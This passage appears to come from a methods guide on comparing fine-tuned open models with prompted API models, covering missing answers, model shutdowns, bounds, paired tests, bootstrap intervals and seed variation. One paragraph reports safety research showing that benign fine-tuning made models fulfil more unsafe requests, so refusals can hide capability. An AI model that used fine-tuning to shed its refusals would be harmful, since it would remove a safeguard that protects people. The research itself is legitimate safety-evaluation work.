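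APIs differ in what they return. The sexism study discussed earlier adjusted the cut-off for GPT-4o's "yes" answers, which requires a probability for that answer. Researchers should therefore check what an API returns before choosing a scoring method that works for every model being compared.

### Smaller test sets and missing answers

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces a benchmark of clock and calendar arithmetic. On the night the clocks go forward, for example, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. The study fine-tuned five open-weight models on 60,011 questions generated from templates and tested them on 10,000 new questions from the same templates. It prompted GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without fine-tuning them, and tested them on 1,000 questions because of the providers' request limits and its budget.

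A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough for most purposes. GPT-5-nano answered 76.9% of them correctly, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. The margin would shrink to about 0.8 points with 10,000 questions, but with only 100 it would be about 8 points, too wide to separate models of similar ability.

A smaller test set does more harm if its mix of questions is different. Questions about the first day of a week make up 24 of the 1,000 but none of the 10,000, a difference that could have changed GPT-5-nano's score by only about 2 points. Researchers can remove the problem by also scoring the open models on the same questions the API model answered, which takes almost no extra computation.

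Missing answers distorted the results more. The study also includes 500 more natural questions, which GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. When the API models received solved examples with these questions, many answers were missing, and the study counted them as wrong.

| GPT-5-nano on the 500 natural questions | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers received | 478 | 456 | 412 |
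| Reported accuracy (%) | 76.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| Accuracy on the answers received (%) | 80.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 |

The study reports that GPT-5-nano and Gemini got worse with more examples. But the last row, calculated from the reported figures, rises slightly, and Gemini's apparent decline from 71.2% to 63.6% becomes an increase from 74.5% to 77.2%. Missing answers could therefore account for the whole decline, although these figures do not prove that more examples helped, because the unanswered questions may have been harder than the rest. Some open-model runs were also incomplete. Researchers should report the number of answers for every model and rerun failed requests.

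Running a full test set may also cost less than researchers expect. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) prompted five open-weight and four API models on 34 political science tasks, totaling 16,425 items per model. At list prices, GPT-5.5 cost about $71 and GPT-5.4-nano about $4. At the same cost per item, 10,000 questions would cost about $43 with GPT-5.5 or $2.40 with GPT-5.4-nano, though longer inputs or more reasoning would raise the price.

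### Decoding settings that do not match

Temperature is a decoding setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen from a model's probabilities. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* used a temperature of zero "where supported", so the API models may have answered with more randomness than the open ones.

Settings for reasoning and output format can affect the comparison. In Hilbig's study, the open models ran with reasoning switched off and had only written instructions to answer in JSON. The OpenAI models reasoned at medium effort, and their API forced the output into the right format. Format made little difference, since only 0.064% of all outputs were unusable. Reasoning may have helped the OpenAI models, so their lead may partly reflect a setting that Hilbig could have turned on for some of the open models.

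### Models that disappear

Nobody can check a published API score after the provider withdraws the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and December 11 for GPT-5. In October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. These dates affect many of the comparisons discussed so far.

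| Closing date | Models | Studies that used them |
|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Tone of newspaper articles |
| December 11, 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | Patents, school essays, calendar arithmetic |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 | Medical terms, sexism, short answers, software tests |

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* appeared in November 2026, weeks before one of its two API models was scheduled to shut down. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, although it gave three months for GPT-4o. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but most researchers will have no access.

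Once GPT-5 is no longer available, critics of the essay study will be unable to repeat it exactly, test whether a better prompt would have raised the model's score, or try the model on new essays. Hilbig adds that an API model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Researchers can reduce these problems by recording the exact version and date and publishing the prompts and every raw answer. Others can then rescore the old answers and compare new models' answers with them question by question.

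### Who still sells fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that several of the studies above used. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will also be unable to start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, so a version of GPT-4o mini trained in the first days of January will last less than two weeks.

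Google is still adding models that customers can fine-tune. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026, when Google already offered the newer Gemini 4 Neon for prompting. Customers have limited control over the training. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three settings they can change: the number of passes over the data, the adapter size, and a learning rate multiplier.

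Amazon sells fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, along with several Llama models, which are open-weight. The only Claude model listed was Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

Researchers can still fill the $A_F$ cell for some closed models, but often not for the model they want to study. For example, a fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku is weak evidence about a current Claude model.

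### Fine-tuning both models to grade short answers

Walsh and colleagues filled all four cells while OpenAI's service was still open to everyone. They used answers from an online tutoring system, in which each lesson has several concepts a learner should mention. In a lesson on invasive species, for example, one concept is that a quick response is important. Subject experts had marked whether each answer showed knowledge of each concept.

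Walsh and colleagues combined fine-tuning with few-shot prompting to teach GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to make better use of examples from new lessons. Each of the 148 training examples contained between 1 and 40 graded answers from a lesson, followed by another answer to grade. They then tested the models on 220 answers from three lessons kept out of training. Although they paired these answers with many different sets of examples to make 17,820 prompts, the results rest on only 220 answers.

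| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.812 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.789 | 0.735 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.587 | 0.165 |
| Llama, fine-tuned for 3 passes | 0.586 | 0.078 |
| Llama, fine-tuned for 6 passes | 0.571 | 0.408 |
| Llama, fine-tuned for 9 passes | 0.554 | 0.376 |
| Llama, fine-tuned for 6 passes with added synthetic examples | 0.721 | 0.653 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini beats every version of Llama on both measures, but the two training runs differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead comes from the model.

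Walsh and colleagues trained Llama with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each. OpenAI does not disclose how it trains, and might have updated more weights or chosen better settings. Walsh and colleagues tried three training lengths for Llama, and the F1 of 0.408 is the best of the three test scores. Choosing the best score favours Llama slightly, but they had too little computing power to search its other settings.

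The training answers may have suited GPT-4o-mini better. The experts had supplied only true-or-false marks, so Walsh and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a justification for each. GPT-4o-mini comes from the same developer and may already have written in a similar way, which would have left it less to learn.

Training data made the largest measured difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash generated 1,000 more examples for 45 cents, and adding them raised Llama's F1 from 0.408 to 0.653. That closed three-quarters of its gap to the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Walsh and colleagues could not train GPT-4o-mini on the synthetic examples, so nobody knows whether it would also have improved.

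Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini as well as small open models. They put the GPT-4o-mini results in an appendix because they could not see or control enough of OpenAI's training to compare the models directly. Their open-model runs show that even minor differences can matter. In the most extreme case, copies of a small Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed and on randomness in how the answers were generated.

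Filling the $A_F$ cell is still worthwhile because it shows what a customer can achieve with the provider's service, which someone choosing a system often needs to know. But the difference between two fine-tuned models then includes the difference between their training procedures, and researchers should say so.

### Bounds for the missing run

A study without $A_F$ can still limit what that run could have shown. The open model's lead with both models fine-tuned equals the reported gap minus the API model's gain from fine-tuning:

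$$O_F - A_F = (O_F - A_P) - (A_F - A_P)$$

If fine-tuning would not lower the API model's score, its gain $A_F - A_P$ is zero or more, and so

$$O_F - A_F \le O_F - A_P$$

The reported gap is therefore the most the open model could lead by if both models were fine-tuned. In the invented example used earlier, the fine-tuned open model scored 86 and the prompted API model 82, so the open model would lead by at most 4 points if the API model were fine-tuned too. It would trail by at most 14, since no score can exceed 100.

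The limit is much more informative when the API model wins. If the prompted API model had scored 90, it would already be 4 points ahead of the open model, and fine-tuning it could only widen the gap, so the missing experiment would not change which model is ahead. When the fine-tuned open model wins, either model could be ahead after both are fine-tuned.

Researchers can make an open model's lead over an API model more informative by stating how many points the API model would need to gain to overturn it. Here the open model leads by 4 points, so the API model would need to gain more than 4. Fine-tuning raised a GPT model's score by 4 to 16 points in four of the studies discussed so far, so a gain of that size would not be unusual. A 30-point lead would be much harder to overturn.

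The calendar study shows both cases. Its fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had no missing answers on either test.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama, fine-tuned | GPT-5-nano, prompted without examples | Llama's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the training templates | 86.6 | 78.0 | +8.6 |
| Natural questions | 39.6 | 73.2 | −33.6 |

On the template questions, Llama's lead would be at most 8.6 points if both models were fine-tuned, and GPT-5-nano might well gain that much from 60,011 training examples. On the natural questions, GPT-5-nano should stay far ahead. Its 33.6-point lead may be somewhat inflated, because a model related to it wrote the questions. The correct answers to 25 questions about numbered weeks are also dates, while the training answers gave week numbers, but this mismatch could have lowered Llama's score by only 5 points at most.

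A better prompt for the API model gives a tighter limit. GPT-5-nano's 78.0% in the table comes from a prompt that explained the calendar rules and answer format. With a plainer prompt, it scored 76.9%, which would have put the limit at 9.7 points. A study that puts little effort into prompting the API model therefore reports a loose limit as well as a weak baseline.

### When fine-tuning lowers a score

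The reported gap is an upper limit on the fine-tuned model's advantage only if fine-tuning would not make the API model worse, and sometimes it does. In the grading study, the fine-tuned Llama trailed GPT-4o-mini by 24.1 points in accuracy before GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 2.3 points and narrowed the gap to 21.8, so the first comparison did not give an upper limit on Llama's advantage. The limit held for F1, because fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's score on that measure. Researchers therefore have to consider the assumption separately for each measure.

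Poor training settings are one reason for such losses. After three passes over the data, Llama's F1 was lower than before training, and it improved only with more passes. A customer who can change only a few settings has fewer ways to correct this.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reason less. Google Cloud explains that a Gemini model fine-tuned on plain answers learns to leave out its thinking process, and advises customers to turn thinking off or down for such models. This may do no harm on a simple classification task, but on a difficult problem, a model that reasons when prompted might lose more from fine-tuning than it gains.

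A third risk is that the test questions differ from the training data. On the natural calendar questions, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open model, scored 46.4% with eight examples in the prompt and 36.6% after fine-tuning on the template questions. Llama also scored slightly higher with eight examples (42.2%) than after fine-tuning (39.6%). Fine-tuning might lower GPT-5-nano's accuracy too, but the drop would have to be more than three times as large as Phi-4's for it to fall behind the fine-tuned Llama.

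The problem largely disappears if the question is how well each model can do at its best. Someone who fine-tunes an API model and gets a worse result can go back to prompting the original. Writing $A^* = \max(A_P, A_F)$ for the better of the two versions, $A^*$ cannot be lower than $A_P$, so

$$O_F - A^* \le O_F - A_P$$

holds whatever fine-tuning does. In practice, people have to choose between the versions on validation data and may sometimes pick the worse one. But a claim about the best available version of each model needs no assumption that fine-tuning helps, while a claim about two fine-tuned models does.

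If leaked test questions have inflated a model's score, fine-tuning would probably not lower it, so the limit holds for that test but may not hold for new questions.

Safety testers face the same limit when they can only prompt a model, because a prompted score may understate what the model can do. Fraser and colleagues gave models 440 unsafe requests before and after fine-tuning them on general questions and answers, which earlier researchers had filtered to remove anything related to safety. Every fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the requests than its base model. The training data did not teach the models how to do harm, so they probably already had much of the relevant ability but had been refusing the requests. A low prompted score can therefore reflect refusals or a poor prompt, and it does not set an upper limit on what someone could get the model to do by training it.

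### Substitutes for the missing run

Prompting both models is the best substitute, and researchers should do it in every study. It takes little work and splits the reported gap into an adaptation effect and a model difference. It cannot show what fine-tuning would do for the API model.

Hilbig's results show why researchers need to run this comparison on their own task. Across the 34 tasks, the best API model beat the best open-weight model by an average of only 0.015 F1, and the open models matched or beat the API models on nine tasks. The two groups were almost level on simple tasks, at 0.740 and 0.735, but the API models led by 0.605 to 0.555 on tasks with many labels or several outputs per item. Hilbig picked the best model of each kind after seeing the results, so these figures are somewhat higher than a researcher who chooses in advance could expect.

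The next best option is a large open-weight stand-in. Researchers choose one that does about as well as the API model when prompted on the same task, fine-tune it on the same data, and use its gain to estimate how much fine-tuning would improve the API model. In Hilbig's study, Gemma 4 31B would be a reasonable stand-in for GPT-5.5 because their average F1 scores were close, at 0.648 and 0.660. Researchers without suitable hardware can pay Google Cloud to run the training, since its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* includes Gemma 4 31B.

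Suppose the stand-in improves from 80 to 89 in the invented example. If the API model also gained 9 points, it would reach 91, and the open model would trail by 5 instead of leading by 4. But models with equal prompted scores can gain very different amounts, for instance because one developer has already trained its model on the test task. Using several stand-ins and reporting the range is therefore safer. If their gains ran from 5 to 12 points, the open model would trail by 1 to 8 points. If one gained only 2, the order of the two models would remain uncertain.

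A closed model can also serve as a stand-in if the same provider lets customers fine-tune it. Gemini 3.8 Flash may resemble a newer Gemini model more closely than Gemma does, but outsiders cannot check how similar the two Gemini models' training was.

Researchers can always narrow the claim, and they must when the other substitutes leave the answer open. This option comes last because it adds no evidence. A suitably narrow claim from the calendar study would be that Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 60,011 template questions, answered new questions from the same templates more accurately than GPT-5-nano did when prompted without examples. The study does not show that Llama is the better model for calendar arithmetic, or that fine-tuning matters more than the choice of model.

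## Testing whether a difference is real and reporting it

A fine-tuned model may score higher than a prompted one because it is better at the task, because it had a lucky training run, or because the test happened to contain questions that suited it. A confidence interval shows how much the lead could vary by chance, but it covers only the sources of chance the researchers measured.

### What a single run hides

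| Source of variation | What could have been different | What one run of each model shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Another sample of similar questions | Enough to estimate it, from the scores on individual items |
| Training seed | The random numbers that set an adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data | Nothing |
| Shots | Which solved examples go in the prompt, and in what order | Nothing |
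| Template | The wording and layout of the questions | Nothing |
| Repeated calls | The answers to the same prompt, sent again | Nothing |

Repeating a test on the same questions measures some of this variation, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, repeated runs would show no variation. Yet a new set of 100 questions would typically change a model's score by about 5 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

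Whether variation between test questions matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider interval. Most comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting are about the wider population, because deployed models answer new questions.

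The choice of training seed can affect accuracy more than the change a study is testing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA using three seeds, and accuracy varied by 7.7 points. The largest effect of any change to data or training method was 6.3 points. The study estimates that detecting an effect of that size would take about 11 training runs per version, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40.

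Models with similar scores can also give different answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.24 points, but pairs of models gave different answers to 5% of the questions on average. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they differed on 21%.

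Fixing the seed does not by itself eliminate variation between training runs. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with the same seed varied almost as much as six runs with different seeds, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 points, because the training software did not force the hardware to calculate in exactly the same way each time.

Prompted models vary too, even at a temperature of zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sent identical prompts repeatedly and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these differences in wording leave the score unchanged. But *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites earlier findings that accuracy can vary by a few points between repeated runs, most of all for reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

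Templates matter less if they all ask for the same kind of answer. Messing (2026) tried four such templates on MMLU in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the uncertainty from 2.7% to 70%.

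### Comparing the models item by item

When both models answer the same questions, researchers should compare their scores on each question before averaging. Hard questions tend to lower both scores and easy ones to raise both, so much of the chance variation from which questions are in the test set cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty because it takes no extra runs.

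Let $p_F$ and $p_P$ be the accuracies of the fine-tuned and prompted models on $n$ items, and $\delta = p_F - p_P$ the lead. If the models had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the lead would be

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_F(1-p_F) + p_P(1-p_P)}{n}}$$

With the same questions, each item contributes a difference of 1 if only the fine-tuned model is right, −1 if only the prompted model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. If $d$ is the share of items on which exactly one model is right, the standard error is

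$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

The patent study by Yousefiramandi and Cooney supplies a real case, in which a fine-tuned Llama scored 86.0% on 400 documents and a prompted Claude 82.3%. Treated as independent samples, the scores have an unpaired standard error of 2.6 points. The interval for the 3.7-point lead is then about 5 points either way, from −1.4 to 8.8, and includes zero. With pairing, the lead is clear of zero if

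$$d < \delta^2\left(1 + \frac{n}{1.96^2}\right) = 0.037^2 \times 105.1 \approx 0.144$$

So exactly one of the two models must be right on fewer than about 14% of the items.

| Share of the 400 items on which exactly one model is right | 95% interval for the 3.7-point lead |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 to 5.9 |
| 10% | 0.6 to 6.8 |
| 14% | 0.1 to 7.3 |
| 20% | −0.7 to 8.1 |
| 27%, as expected if the models' errors were unrelated | −1.4 to 8.8 |

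The true share for Llama and Claude could be on either side of 14%. Yousefiramandi and Cooney ran paired tests only between fine-tuned models. On these documents, their interval for Llama against a fine-tuned Mistral is 6 points wide, which implies a share of about 9%. But two models trained on the same labels probably make more similar mistakes than a trained model and a prompted one. Wang's rule of thumb is that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of one model's score. At 84% accuracy, this gives a margin of 3.6 points, which the 3.7-point lead would barely exceed. Comparing the two models' saved answers would settle the question without new runs.

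### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap gets an interval by resampling the test set, without a formula for the standard error:

1. Put both models' scores for each item in one row.
2. Draw $n$ rows at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate both models' overall scores on the drawn rows, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, for example 10,000.
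5. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Suppose that, on a 400-item test, there are 36 items that only the fine-tuned model gets right and 21 that only the prompted model gets right. The fine-tuned model leads by 15 items, or 3.75 points, and the bootstrap interval would run from about 0.1 to 7.4 points. Drawing items separately for each model in step 2 would break the pairing and bring back the wide interval.

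Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages such as accuracy, where the formula works well. The bootstrap is more useful for F1, which is not an average of item scores. Researchers recalculate each model's F1 on every resample.

A lead this close to the limit can be significant under one test but not another. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 21 if each model were equally likely to be the one that is right. Its usual approximation gives $p = 0.047$, but the exact version gives about 0.06. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found the same disagreement in a public comparison of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, with $p$ values of 0.049 and 0.054. Researchers should choose the test before seeing the results and describe such a lead as borderline.

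Both the formula and the bootstrap assume that the items are independent. If a test asks several questions about one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for such related questions made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading comprehension test. A bootstrap can do this by drawing whole groups of related items. In the short-answer grading study, for example, it should draw learners' answers rather than the many prompts built from each answer.

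### How many test items a comparison needs

Researchers can estimate the required number of items before running a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

items. For a 3.7-point lead this is about 570 items if $d$ is 10%, 790 if it is 14% and 1,140 if it is 20%. A small pilot test can provide an estimate of $d$. With 400 items and $d$ at 14%, a true lead of 3.7 points would reach significance only about half the time.

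Kotawala shows how a common shortcut gives about half the number of test items needed. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their item scores have a correlation of 0.30. A textbook formula for unpaired data gives 736 items, which the researcher multiplies by $1 - 0.30$ to allow for pairing, getting 515. The correct number is 1,028. The shortcut fails because 736 includes the variance of only one model's scores, when the variance of a difference depends on both. Some calculators give 1,471 instead, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives nearly the right answer. It is safer to use the variance of the paired differences from the start.

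Many published comparisons are too small by this standard. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 11 had too few items for a lead of the observed size. These 11 included all seven leads of 2 points or less and none above 5 points. MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, had too few for four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten, rising to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject. The models in these comparisons may still differ, but the tests are too small to detect such leads reliably.

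Averaging several answers to each question also helps when a model's answers vary. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question from each model instead of using one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Adding more answers eventually stops helping because it cannot remove the variation between questions.

### Combining items and seeds

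An interval based on test items alone can exclude zero for a difference that disappears when the model is retrained. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 items lowered the error rate by 1.0 point with one seed, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.0. With three new seeds, the average error rates for the two training sets were almost identical.

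If researchers train the model $m$ times and test the prompted model with $k$ sets of shots, the standard error of the average lead is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n} + \frac{s^2}{m} + \frac{t^2}{k}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $t$ the standard deviation between sets of shots. More test items reduce only the first term, and more training runs or sets of shots reduce only the other two. The second break-even point discussed earlier uses the full spread between runs instead.

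Seed variation could change the conclusion about the patents. In a later experiment, Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained the same Llama configuration with four seeds, which averaged 85.3% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. That reduces the lead over Claude from 3.7 points, based on a single run, to 3.0. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the items, the interval for the 3.0-point lead runs from −0.3 to 6.3, even without allowing for different shots in Claude's prompt. At the same level of disagreement, the interval for the single-run lead would have excluded zero.

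*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which covers both sources of variation. Each round draws training runs and test items with replacement and averages the drawn runs' scores on the drawn items. The researcher then subtracts the prompted model's score on the same items. If the prompted model has only one set of answers, those answers stay fixed, and the interval does not reflect how they would have changed with other shots or repeated calls.

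Researchers should pair the models by item, but usually not by seed, because seed 42 in a training run has no connection to seed 42 in an API call. Pairing by seed may not help even when both methods involve training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 15 shared seeds. Seeds that produced better results with one method tended to produce slightly worse results with the other, so pairing by seed widened the interval.

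A few seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread in scores. *AQLoRA* found that one method's variance was 71 times the other's with three runs of each, but 1.2 times with six. Papers should therefore list the score of every run, including failed runs.

### Choosing the best score on the test set

When researchers pick the best of many prompts or checkpoints on the test set, its score is partly luck. For $K$ equally good options, Messing gives the expected inflation as

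$$E[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_K)] \cdot \sigma$$

where the $Z$ values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the luck that differs between options.

Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and for any two of them, exactly one gives the right answer on 10% of 400 items. Then $\sigma$ is about 1.1 points, and the expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws is 1.87. The top-scoring prompt will therefore score about 2.1 points above its true accuracy on average, which is more than half of a 3.7-point lead. If the prompts differ in quality, some of the top scorer's advantage is real, but the test score still exaggerates it. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other more, so choosing among them usually inflates the score less.

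Choosing the best result from several attempts distorts a comparison most when one side gets more attempts. Llama's 86.0% is the highest of 31 results that Yousefiramandi and Cooney list for fine-tuned generative models on the storage patents, while Claude's 82.3% is the best of three prompts. Both scores are probably somewhat too high, and Llama's may be more so.

Choosing on validation data avoids this inflation. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for it, because the interval is centred on the inflated score. A larger test set reduces only the part that comes from luck in the test items. Messing illustrates this with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. Researchers had found that 27 private versions of Llama 4 were tested there before launch. With about 3,500 votes per model, publishing the best of 27 equally good versions would inflate its rating by an estimated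 10 points. If one language model with one prompt replaced the human voters, the inflation would be 41 points, enough to make a model appear to win 56% of its contests against an equally good one. Averaging over three language models and five prompts would reduce the inflation to 7 points.

Testing many pairs of models creates a similar problem. With 20 independent tests of equally good models, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for every comparison made, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

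### A form for reporting or judging a comparison

The form below lists what a reader needs to judge a comparison, filled in with an invented example. If a published study does not report the information for a row, readers should narrow its conclusion accordingly. An interval that includes zero can be called a "tie" as Jeong and colleagues use the word, meaning that the test did not separate the models, but it does not show that they are equal.

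| Row | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For sorting our patents, the fine-tuned open model is more accurate than the prompted API model. |
| Runs made | Open model prompted (62.0%) and fine-tuned with five seeds (average 86.0%). API model prompted (82.3%), not fine-tuned because the provider does not offer it. |
| Labelled examples | Each side could use 1,500 training and 300 validation examples. The API model's prompt contains five of them. |
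| Tuning trials | 20 training settings for the open model and 20 prompts for each model, all compared on validation data. |
| Prompts | The best validation prompt for each model, with the full text and shots published. |
| Model version and date | Exact names of both models. API answers collected on November 2–4, 2026, and published. |
| Scoring rule | Exact match with the category name. Unreadable answers count as wrong (none from the fine-tuned model, three from the API model). |
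| Interval | Lead of 3.7 points, 95% interval 1.1 to 6.3, from resampling 800 test items and five training runs. The API model's answers are held fixed. |
| Conclusion allowed | On patents like these, the fine-tuned open model is more accurate than the API model with this prompt. The study does not show which would be more accurate if both were fine-tuned. |
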